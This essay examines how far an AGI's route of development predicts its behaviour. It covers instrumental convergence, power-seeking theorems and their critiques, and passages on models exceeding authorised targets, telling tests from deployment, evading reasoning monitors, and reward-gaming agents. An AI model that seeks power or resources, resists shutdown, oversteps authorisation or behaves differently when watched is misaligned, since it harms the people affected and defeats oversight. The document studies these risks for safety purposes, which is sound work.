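# Predicting the behaviour of artificial general intelligence from how it is made: emergence, evolution, brain modelling and language training

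## The four routes and what it means to predict a system's behaviour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Writers on the subject have imagined four main routes to AGI, where a route is the process by which an AI system gets its abilities and dispositions. AGI might emerge unplanned as AI systems grow, develop through a process like biological evolution, be modelled on the human brain, or be trained on human language. People often predict a system's behaviour from its route. For example, they expect an evolved system to be ruthlessly selfish, a copied brain to be humane, or a system trained on human writing to think roughly as people do. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on what happens along each route and on what counts as predicting a system's behaviour.

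Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, found no agreed definition of AGI, so the target of the prediction is itself unclear. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", Google DeepMind as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks. A machine could therefore meet Google DeepMind's definition but not Microsoft's. None of the three specifies whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or some average. Fletcher and Khan also report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, which is one reason to treat today's systems as evidence about AGI and not merely as its forerunners.

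### Growth and emergence

The first route starts with a working system. Engineers make it bigger or connect more parts, and at some size it does things that nobody specified and that smaller versions, or the single parts, cannot do. This is called emergence. A well-known example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of a large body of text, mostly from the internet, but it could also do arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies once a user typed in a few examples. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argued that researchers discover such behaviours more often than they engineer them.

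Emergence can occur in any of the other three routes, so it is a property of the result and not a construction method. A bigger language model still learns from text, a bigger population of evolving programs still evolves, and a bigger brain model is still a brain model. Knowing that AGI "emerged" is therefore not enough to know how anybody made it or whether anyone could have predicted it. Somebody might still have forecast an ability that nobody specified, perhaps from a trend across smaller models.

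### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search repeatedly scores and changes a population of candidates, which may be programs, neural networks or plans. A programmer supplies the first population and writes a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score. The computer drops the low-scoring candidates and copies the rest with changes, either editing one candidate (mutation) or splicing two (crossover). It repeats this with each new generation for as many rounds as the budget allows. The programmer chooses the fitness function and the permitted kinds of change but does not design the solution.

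*EvoMAS* (2026) applied this loop to teams of AI agents. Each candidate was a whole team, defined by the instructions for each agent, the language model behind it, and the layout that governs which agent passes work to which. On a benchmark of software repairs, the pool grew from 3 teams to 22. The evolved teams had features absent from the starting pool, including agents that specialised in checking or in splitting problems up, and layouts that cut the number of agents by about 70%. This is an example of emergence within evolution, on a small enough scale that the researchers could list what emerged.

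A forecaster who hears only that an AI system "evolved" does not know which process took place. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three. The first, which it calls Darwinian, is selection among existing model or agent variants. In the second, which it calls Lamarckian, later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. AI developers can arrange this kind of inheritance, although in biology genes do not pass on what parents learned in life. In the third, the AI agent itself controls where the search effort goes.

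### Modelling the brain

Brain modelling covers two rather different projects. One, whole brain emulation, aims to build a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal and, where possible, switch some neurons on or off to see the effect. After the animal dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. The researchers then add model neurons to the map and tune them until they reproduce the recordings. To test the result,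 they compare it with recordings they did not use for tuning, or give it a simulated or robotic body and watch whether it behaves like the original animal.

Brain-like AI borrows the brain's learning principles or architecture without copying any individual brain. Unlike an emulation, it has no original person whose character could help forecasters predict its behaviour.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Given the same inputs, a simulation matches its target's outputs without necessarily reproducing what caused them. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions and do well on anything resembling the diary. If asked about a childhood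 memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different inner workings are consistent with the same text.

A friend of the diarist could therefore predict the diary model quite well in familiar situations but be badly wrong in others, and the model's fluent prose would not show where the predictions become unreliable. Emulation gives better grounds for prediction, but only as far as the copy is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation using seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. They treat accuracy separately, so a model can have the right kinds of parts and still be a poor likeness. On two of the scales, cell types and timing, their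 examples of pure simulation are ordinary artificial neural networks, which typically have one kind of neuron and do not model time, so the name "neural network" is a weak reason to expect such a system to behave like a brain.

### Predicting human text

The fourth route has two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) uses the example "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___". A good predictor assigns much of the probability to words such as "drink" and "study" and almost none to "aardvark".

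The loss measures how well the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "drink" a probability of one in four and "drink" came next, the loss is 2 bits; at one in two, it would have been 1 bit. The pretraining loss is the average over a long text the model has never seen. Perplexity expresses the loss as, roughly, a number of equally likely next words, which is four in the first case and two in the second.

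Next-word prediction can lead to general abilities because, on Wei's account, doing it on enough data is "massively multi-task learning". Predicting different sentences requires grammar, facts, arithmetic or a sense of how people spend their weekends. The task can also require more than human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factorise, which is far harder for large numbers. Yudkowsky grants that no model will manage this for very large primes, but the example shows that predicting human text is a different task from writing it. Together with the diary, it weakens the inference from "trained on human text" to "human-like", because the text does not determine what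 happens inside the model, and predicting it can require skills that the writers did not have.

Loss, which measures a model's prediction error, also explains growth in ability better than size does. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared language models that differed in size and amount of training text but had the same architecture and drew their text from the same source. Models with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. This suggests that larger models do more because they predict better, so forecasters should track prediction error rather than parameter count.

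In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant or an agent. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods. Supervised finetuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Preference finetuning uses human judgements of which answers are better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check.

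In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, for instance in mathematics, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a program that checks the answer or a second model that has learned what people prefer. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable, and the altered model tries again. The score plays the same role as a fitness function in evolution, but the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each parameter, whereas evolution in its simplest form makes random changes and keeps those that happen to help.

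Researchers have not settled how much each stage contributes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training the predictor. Yet the second stage can add a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The source of a model's character is also unsettled. Some researchers think that post-training mainly selects among personas, which are characters the predictor has already learned to simulate.

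### The mix in today's systems

Today's frontier systems, the most capable yet built, use the language route followed by reinforcement learning. Anthropic (2026), in the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and synthetic data generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training". OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reported alignment improvements in both the composition of the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning.

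None of these accounts includes a scanned brain. Evolution plays a mostly peripheral role, as a search that uses finished language models, and even there the routes overlap. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), an agent built on a language model conducts the evolutionary search itself. It gets a file of instructions and access to a test environment, then chooses which candidate to edit, how often to test it, what to accept and when to stop, with no outer loop fixing these choices. Predicting the outcome therefore requires considering the language model's tendencies as well as the fitness function. "AI trained on language" is also too coarse a description of a frontier system to support much of a forecast, since a disposition might come from the text, the examples, the human ratings or the automatic scoring.

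### Abilities, goals and actions

A forecaster can try to predict a system's abilities, goals or actions. Abilities are what the system can do if someone elicits the performance. Goals are what it works towards, either for their own sake (final goals) or as a means to something else (instrumental goals). Actions are what it does in a particular situation. Predicting one of these correctly does not ensure correct predictions of the others. For example, in the same system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be the most capable model it had trained and placed its behaviour in alignment tests slightly behind that of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and less capable model.

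For actions there is a fairly exact way to say what a prediction achieves. Holtzman and colleagues treat a model as a function that takes an input and some randomness and returns an output. A "behaviour", in their sense, is a simpler function from the same input to some feature of the output, for example whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. The worth of such a rule is the mutual information between its predictions and the model's outputs:

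I(output; rule) = H(output) − H(output | rule)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If a model answers yes or no equally often, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A rule that always predicts the right answer removes all of it, and a rule that is right nine times in ten, whichever answer it predicts, removes about 0.53 bits. The figure depends on which inputs are averaged, so a rule can do very well on the questions people usually ask and fail on strange ones. Holtzman and colleagues also note the degenerate case in which a model uses no randomness, so a copy of it predicts it perfectly but explains nothing.

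### Before building, after inspection, during use

The evidence available to a forecaster depends on the stage of a system's development. Before anyone builds the system, there are only plans, theory and the record of earlier systems. General arguments, such as Bostrom's three ways of predicting a superintelligent system, are most useful at this stage. Loss is the best-developed tool at this stage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, though it does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows. The trend in loss can also change unexpectedly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's published figures and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell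 by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier line would have underestimated the later pace by a factor of about seven.

Once a system exists, its developers can predict its behaviour by running a copy of it, provided that the test resembles real use. In 2023 Holtzman and colleagues wrote that language models had an advantage over most complex systems because researchers could repeat experiments on them without observer effects. That advantage has since shrunk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that evaluations and real usage appear to be largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, but a model that distinguishes the two could behave differently in tests than in deployment, which would make test results a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

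During use, forecasts become short-term and specific, such as whether an agent is about to do something it should not. OpenAI runs classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of its Astra-class models and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. Forecasting seconds ahead with the model's reasoning in view is much easier than forecasting years ahead from a description of the route, but it leaves much less time to act. It can also become harder with a newer model. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

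### Scoring a forecast

Predictability is how well a forecaster with stated information, at a stated time, can say what a system will do. The usual measure is the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability *f* that an event will happen, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score is (*f* − *o*)², so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

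That last number makes the score useful for testing confident theories. Someone who says 90% every time and is right in nine cases out of ten averages 0.09. If the same person is right in only six out of ten, the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. They would have to be right in seven out of ten to match that.

One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that Astra never did. Before Astra's release, a forecaster who knew only that it would come by the same broad route as Sol might have predicted 48% for Astra too. The squared error would have been 0.23 on each run, barely better than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%. A second forecaster, who had seen some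 trial runs of the finished model and predicted 2%, would have had an error of 0.0004. Both models came by the same route in outline, so whatever changed the behaviour lay in the details. OpenAI had designed the test with an earlier incident in mind, so it had good reason to train against that behaviour.

Comparing two forecasters who differ only in whether they know a system's route shows whether the route helps predict its behaviour. If the forecaster who knows that the system evolved, or learned from text, scores no better than the other, knowing the route did not improve the forecast, however plausible the explanation linking the route to the behaviour. Forecasts about goals are harder to score because no event plainly settles whether a system had a given goal. A forecaster first has to translate the goal into something observable, such as whether the system resists a shutdown or breaks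 a rule when it has the chance. If the forecast then fails, the system may have had a different goal, or the translation may simply have been bad.

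## General arguments: inferring behaviour from design, origin or goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempt to set out general principles for predicting a system that nobody has built yet. He considered the motives of a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, and concluded that a forecaster could not infer its goals from its intelligence alone. The forecaster could still reason from the competence of the machine's designers, from the mind it was copied from (if there was one), and from the means that almost any goal requires.

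### Intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom begins by warning against picturing machines as people. The brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds, however different the two seemed. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because evolution tends to produce creatures that do, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Somebody could build one whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks this would be easier than building one with human values.

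Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises the example. It holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defends the thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is morally right and then want to do it. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, he argues, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind that could not hold a complicated goal, or a machine that strongly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

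The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely, so it doesn't rule out prediction. A newborn baby could grow up speaking any language, but anyone who knows where the family lives can usually guess which. Similarly, a forecaster who can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence may be able to infer them from how it was made. Bostrom's three bases for prediction are design competence, inheritance and convergent instrumental reasons.

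### Design competence

If designers can give a system a stable goal of their choosing, anyone who knows that goal can predict that the system will pursue it. For systems trained on language, this depends mostly on post-training, since pre-training aims only at accurate prediction of text. The forecaster has to assume that the examples, ratings and automatic graders reward what the developers want, and that the model learns this goal rather than another that earned the same rewards.

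Both assumptions have failed in simple systems, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several cases. In one, the score was wrong. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the score was fine, but a different goal earned as much reward in training. The agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

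Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes in language models, because these models understand a good deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence of how a model behaves while carrying out a task. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target, even though it could presumably have explained what an authorised target was.

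With evolutionary search, design competence needs the same two assumptions about the fitness function. Selection depends only on the score, so if two candidates have different goals but score equally well, the search won't favour the one its programmer would have preferred. Emergent behaviour is harder to predict from design, because by definition nobody specified it. A forecaster would have to assume that the smaller system's goals survive its growth. That assumption isn't absurd, since a system can gain an ability without gaining a new goal, as GPT-3 did not need a different goal to do arithmetic.

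Brain emulation hardly uses design competence, because the engineers choose no goal and need skill mainly to copy the brain accurately. The makers of brain-like AI, by contrast, would have to decide what their system finds rewarding and know how reward signals become settled motives over a long period of learning.

### Inheritance

Bostrom proposed predicting the behaviour of a whole brain emulation from the person it copies. A good enough copy should have that person's motives, and might keep some of them even after engineers had made it superintelligent. But he cautions that copying the brain, running the emulation or enhancing it could each corrupt those motives.

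Anyone who predicts that brain-like AI will have human motives must assume that those motives come from the brain's general architecture and learning rules, and not from particular inherited wiring or from growing up in a human body among other humans.

Human text is a looser template. Millions of people with conflicting aims wrote it, and it includes villains as well as saints. Predicting that a system will inherit human motives from text therefore requires assuming which of these characters it will resemble, and that it will adopt their motives rather than only learn to describe them. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o supports the claim that a system can learn from text what people value, but according to the orthogonality thesis, it could know this without sharing those values.

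An evolved program is not modelled on humans, though it might share motives with other evolved creatures. That inference works for Bostrom's alien because the alien's ancestors had to eat, avoid injury and raise young. It applies to software only if the software faced similar pressures, and a search that scores teams of agents on repairing code does not expose them to predators. Searches that do select for survival are a separate case. If general intelligence emerges as a smaller system grows, it can inherit dispositions only from that smaller system, so the inference again depends on assuming that dispositions persist through growth.

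### Convergent reasons and a toy case

The last basis is the most ambitious, because it is meant to allow predictions even when a system's final goals are unknown. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that certain things help with almost any goal, so an intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. He lists preserving itself, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. For example, a machine cannot calculate the digits of pi or count grains of sand after someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on.

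A small example shows where the thesis gets its force. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, A. The right door leads to a room where the agent can pick any one of three outcomes, B, C or D. Nobody knows what the agent values, so give each outcome a value drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The agent goes left only if A beats all three of the others. If A is worth *x*, each of the others is worth less than *x* with probability *x*, and all three are with probability *x*³. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives

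∫₀¹ *x*³ d*x* = 1/4

so the agent goes right three times in four. One can also see this without calculus: each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right. With 99 outcomes on the right, the figure would be 99%.

The effect disappears if a lottery, rather than the agent, picks among B, C and D. The right door is then worth the average of the three, and the agent prefers it only half the time. The same happens if B, C and D are the same car in three colours and the agent doesn't care about colour. A penalty of 0.25 for going right, a quarter of the whole range of values, also lowers the agent's chance of going right from 75% to about 50%.

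Convergent reasons apply without knowledge of a system's final goal, but they assume that the system is an agent with long-term goals, and how well this assumption holds depends on the route. A large network of connected AI systems might show new abilities without acting as one agent. An evolved program may pursue something that its fitness function rewarded within a few seconds of simulated time, so it would have little use for stored resources. A language model gets many of its tasks from users, and most of those are short. An emulation's goals are human ones, so the forecaster already knows roughly what they are, and experience of humans is a better guide than assuming goals drawn at random. Thorstad points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank to get it, and fewer still would like to rule the world.

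### A formal version

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formalized the argument about resources as theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value.

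Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what an agent would do with a region it does not care about, such as the one where people live. They consider plans that return more resources than they use, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it takes to make them. Let *u* be the most value the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, and let *U* be what it can achieve elsewhere with them. If *U* is greater than *u*, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region, whereas critics had suggested that a powerful machine would leave it alone.

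A modest amount of concern for the region does not change this. If Δ*u* is the largest difference that the state of the region could make to the agent's total, the agent still takes the resources whenever

*U* > *u* + Δ*u*

Suppose the agent can reach a value of 100 without the region and 130 with it. It takes the resources if the region matters to it by at most 20, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this if the region matters by 40.

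A toy world made of bits illustrates this. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are four bits in a region it does not care about and four 0s in a region it does, the agent burns the first four and uses the energy to turn the others into 1s. In a region it cares about, it turns what it can into 1s and burns nearly everything left over. Either way, people who liked the original pattern lose it. The model also allows for trade, but only while trading gains the agent more than taking would.

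The theorems are sound, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they are not mathematically difficult. They are limited as forecasts because they assume an agent that always finds the best possible plan and stands outside the world it acts on. Real systems rely on approximations and may never find that plan. The theorems also assume that the agent cares little about the region, with no estimate of how often this would be true of a real system.

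### The objections

Much of the criticism starts from the difference between benefiting from something and pursuing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad adds that the argument from convergence to catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would find some power useful.

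Gallow then models unknown goals with a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Every possible history of the world has the same expected value for her, and how much she values one is independent of how much she values any other. Because these histories include her own actions, she may care about means as well as results. Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. He concludes that for most of the goals on Bostrom's list, including survival, self-improvement, technology and resources, the chance that Sia would pursue each is at most 50%.

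Gallow does find that Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or open up more choices later. The two-door example shows the last of these tendencies, so he accepts the figure of three in four, but he denies that it amounts to seeking power or safety. For example, Sia might be offered either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she gets the same offer again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia, whose desires are random, is more likely to choose it, although doing so is hardly self-preservation. A tendency may also be slight. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but both choices are unlikely.

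When Gallow posted a draft online under the title *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter replied that his proof compares whole plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about first steps. In the example of the two doors, the four plans are to go left for A or right for B, C or D. As Gallow proves, each plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it, but the best plan starts with going right three times out of four. Similarly, if gathering resources opens up many plans, it can be the likely first move even though no particular plan that includes it is favoured. Gallow accepted that having more plans counts in favour of gathering resources, but answered that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he did not know which effect would be larger.

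The commenter then proposed a deterministic world in which the number of available actions stays the same. The state of this world is a list of numbers, and an ordinary action changes one of them by 0.01. After the agent improves its technology, an action changes one by 0.1. The agent can then reach far more states in the time it has, so for most randomly chosen targets it does better by improving its technology first. This seems right if the agent cares mostly about the final state. The advantage shrinks if the agent cares just as much about how it spends its time, as Gallow's Sia may.

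Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different objection to Bostrom's argument, which depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. On the account of promotion that Sharadin finds most workable, an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative, by making success more likely than the alternative would. Acquiring extreme resources promotes nearly every goal compared with acquiring none, but this is worrying only if the agent has to choose between those two. An agent that acquired extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be worrying, but for many goals the extra resources don't make success more likely. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

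Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still be slightly unsure that it had counted correctly, so it would use extra resources to check repeatedly, as long as checking didn't use up anything it cared about and it had nothing better to do. Goals without a natural end, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, would give it even more use for resources. Sharadin answers that even with such goals, pursuing vast resources is hard and can go badly wrong, so a moderate plan may still offer a better chance of success. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make the downsides of acquiring resources very small. Gallow replies to arguments of this kind that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so nobody who doesn't know its desires can assume that the downsides are small.

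### The premise that decides the dispute

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence. He also draws goals at random, requiring that swapping the values of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged and that no set of goals is ruled out from the start. (The two-door result needs only the first requirement, apart from ties, since it makes each outcome equally likely to be the best.) Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting. But one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune that must stay in one country and a modest job that allows travel to fifty are both useful, but which is more useful depends on a person's plans.

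The ambiguity lessens when an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would let it achieve almost anything its other options could, so an agent with almost any goal has reason to seek it if doing so requires little sacrifice. Convergence is therefore most useful for predicting behaviour in the situation that worries Bostrom, and of rather little use for predicting how an agent would choose among ordinary jobs.

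These writers disagree less about the mathematics than they first appear to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares derive their result for agents that care little about the region in question. Sharadin's result depends on whether goals can make use of extreme resources. Gallow and Tarsney must first assign a probability to every possible goal. The deciding premise is that a real system's goals resemble a random draw from all possible goals, but nobody chooses goals that way. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it than to want one of the countless alternatives, though he sets this point aside for the sake of argument. Another commenter on his draft went further and held that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that training produces.

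That commenter seems to be right, so a forecaster who relies on convergent reasons still has to consider the route. The forecast depends on whether the route tends to produce goals with no natural end, how much the resulting systems care about people, and what opportunities they will have. Training could push in either direction. Developers reward models for being helpful, which should make their goals safer than goals drawn at random, but they also reward agents for finishing long and difficult tasks, for which extra resources are often useful. Without settling this, Tarsney still concludes that as long as nobody can reliably check an agent's goals before releasing it, nobody should be extremely confident that it has no tendency to seek power. That may be enough for someone planning safety measures, but it is a modest forecast of what a particular system will do.

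### Predicting the result but not the moves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a casual player facing a strong chess program cannot predict the program's next move but can predict with great confidence who will win. If the player can narrow each move down to four equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is 2 bits per move. If the program wins 99 games in 100 and loses the other, the uncertainty about the result is only 0.08 bits.

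An observer can predict that a stronger game-playing program will win without predicting its moves, because many different sequences of moves end in a win and the program steers towards one of them. When the opponent does something unexpected, the program changes its moves but still aims to win. Predicting the result requires knowing only the program's aim and how much stronger it is than its opponent. A bigger gap in strength makes the result more certain but the moves harder to guess.

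Predicting an agent's behaviour from its goals requires knowing what those goals are. A grandmaster playing a six-year-old may be trying to lose, in which case a forecaster who assumes the grandmaster wants to win will confidently predict the wrong result. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, and intelligence and goals can vary independently, this kind of error is possible however intelligent the agent is.

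Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. In his proof, a person who could predict all of the system's decisions could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any person.

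The argument is narrower than it may seem. It concerns predicting every decision, and a beginner can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as those where only one move is legal. It also concerns an unaided person, not one who can run a copy of the system. Yampolskiy grants that people can do better than chance and can sometimes predict overall outcomes. He also cites Rice's theorem, a computer science result which implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem applies equally to hand-written, evolved and trained programs, and it doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program.

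His more troubling point is that many paths lead to any desirable result, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. The problem is easy to miss in chess, because nobody outside the game minds how the program wins, but in medicine the method matters a great deal. A forecaster could correctly predict that a machine would find a cure for cancer and still miss what mattered most, that it would give people tumours in the process. Bostrom accepts the same limit on his own argument, which may let us predict that a superintelligent agent will seek resources, but not how.

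### Generality and autonomy instead of route

These arguments all infer a system's behaviour from its design, origin or goals. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay urging governments to prevent the building of AGI, puts more weight on what kind of system it is. He distinguishes between predicting a system's scope (the areas in which it operates), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (its actual outputs). A chess program's results are surprising, but it only plays chess. Aguirre holds that narrow AI is generally like this, whereas general-purpose AI can be unpredictable in all three respects. His example is GPT-4, which, like GPT-3, developed abilities its makers had not intended.

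He also expects systems that act with little supervision or follow aims of their own to be less predictable than passive and obedient ones. A simple calculation supports him as far as actions are concerned. If a forecaster is right about each step 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all of the first hundred steps is 37%. The same model is therefore harder to predict when it works alone for a day than when it answers one question. The final result may still be predictable, as in chess, but only if the forecaster knows the goal and the agent is good at reaching it.

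Aguirre thinks generality and autonomy are only part of the explanation. He also blames the way developers currently train AI, and he thinks careful construction could in principle produce systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour. The method of construction therefore matters to him, though mainly for whether it provides such guarantees. If generality and autonomy were the whole explanation, it would hardly matter whether an AGI had evolved, copied a brain or learned from text, because any AGI would be general and most would be autonomous. His view also suggests that a fair test of the four routes would compare systems that are equally general and equally autonomous. Otherwise, a forecaster might credit evolution with making a program predictable when it was predictable only because it could do just one thing.

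## Arguments about AI modelled on the brain

People have more practice at predicting one another than at predicting any other intelligent system. Forecasters could use that practice on a machine that worked just like a human brain, which is the idea behind Bostrom's prediction by inheritance. The practice might not help with a machine that copied only some parts of the brain, because it could have human abilities without the motives that normally go with them.

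The benefit could vanish quickly if the copying is imperfect. Suppose that a person's kindness depends on 20 mechanisms, all of which have to work, and that a copying process preserves each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 99%, all 20 survive 82% of the time. At 90% the figure is 12%, and at 50% it is about one in a million. Nobody knows how many mechanisms kindness needs, or whether a brain can be kind without a few of them, and much of the debate about brain-like AI depends on the answers.

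### Why Bostrom ranks brain-like AI last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the safety of whole brain emulation, brain-like AI (which he calls neuromorphic) and synthetic AI, which engineers design without copying the brain. He first assumes, for the sake of argument, that brain-like AI is the least safe of the three. He later defends this ranking, arguing that brain-like designs are probably less safe than synthetic ones, although some synthetic designs would be less safe than some brain-like ones. He leaves open whether emulation or synthetic AI would be safer.

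One of his reasons is that engineers who copy pieces of biology may get a working system without knowing why it works, whereas engineers who build from first principles usually have to understand what they build. In an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he compares this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. His other reason is that brain-like AI would not have human motives by default. An emulation also relies on copying, but a good copy would include the human motives.

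The first reason is weaker now than in 2014, because Bostrom was comparing brain-like AI with an alternative whose designers would understand it. Developers of today's frontier systems lack that understanding, since they choose the data and the training method but nobody designs the inner workings that result. The second reason still holds, and language models may strengthen it. They at least learn from text what people value, as Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o suggests, though this does not mean they have those values themselves.

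### Eth's J-curve

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) presents the argument as a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. One line slopes steadily down, because a more brain-like system is messier and so harder to align with whatever values its makers choose. A second line rises steeply near a full copy, because a system that is very similar to a brain already contains human values. Together they form a J-shaped curve, on which AI built from scratch starts fairly high, brain-like AI is lowest and brain emulation is highest.

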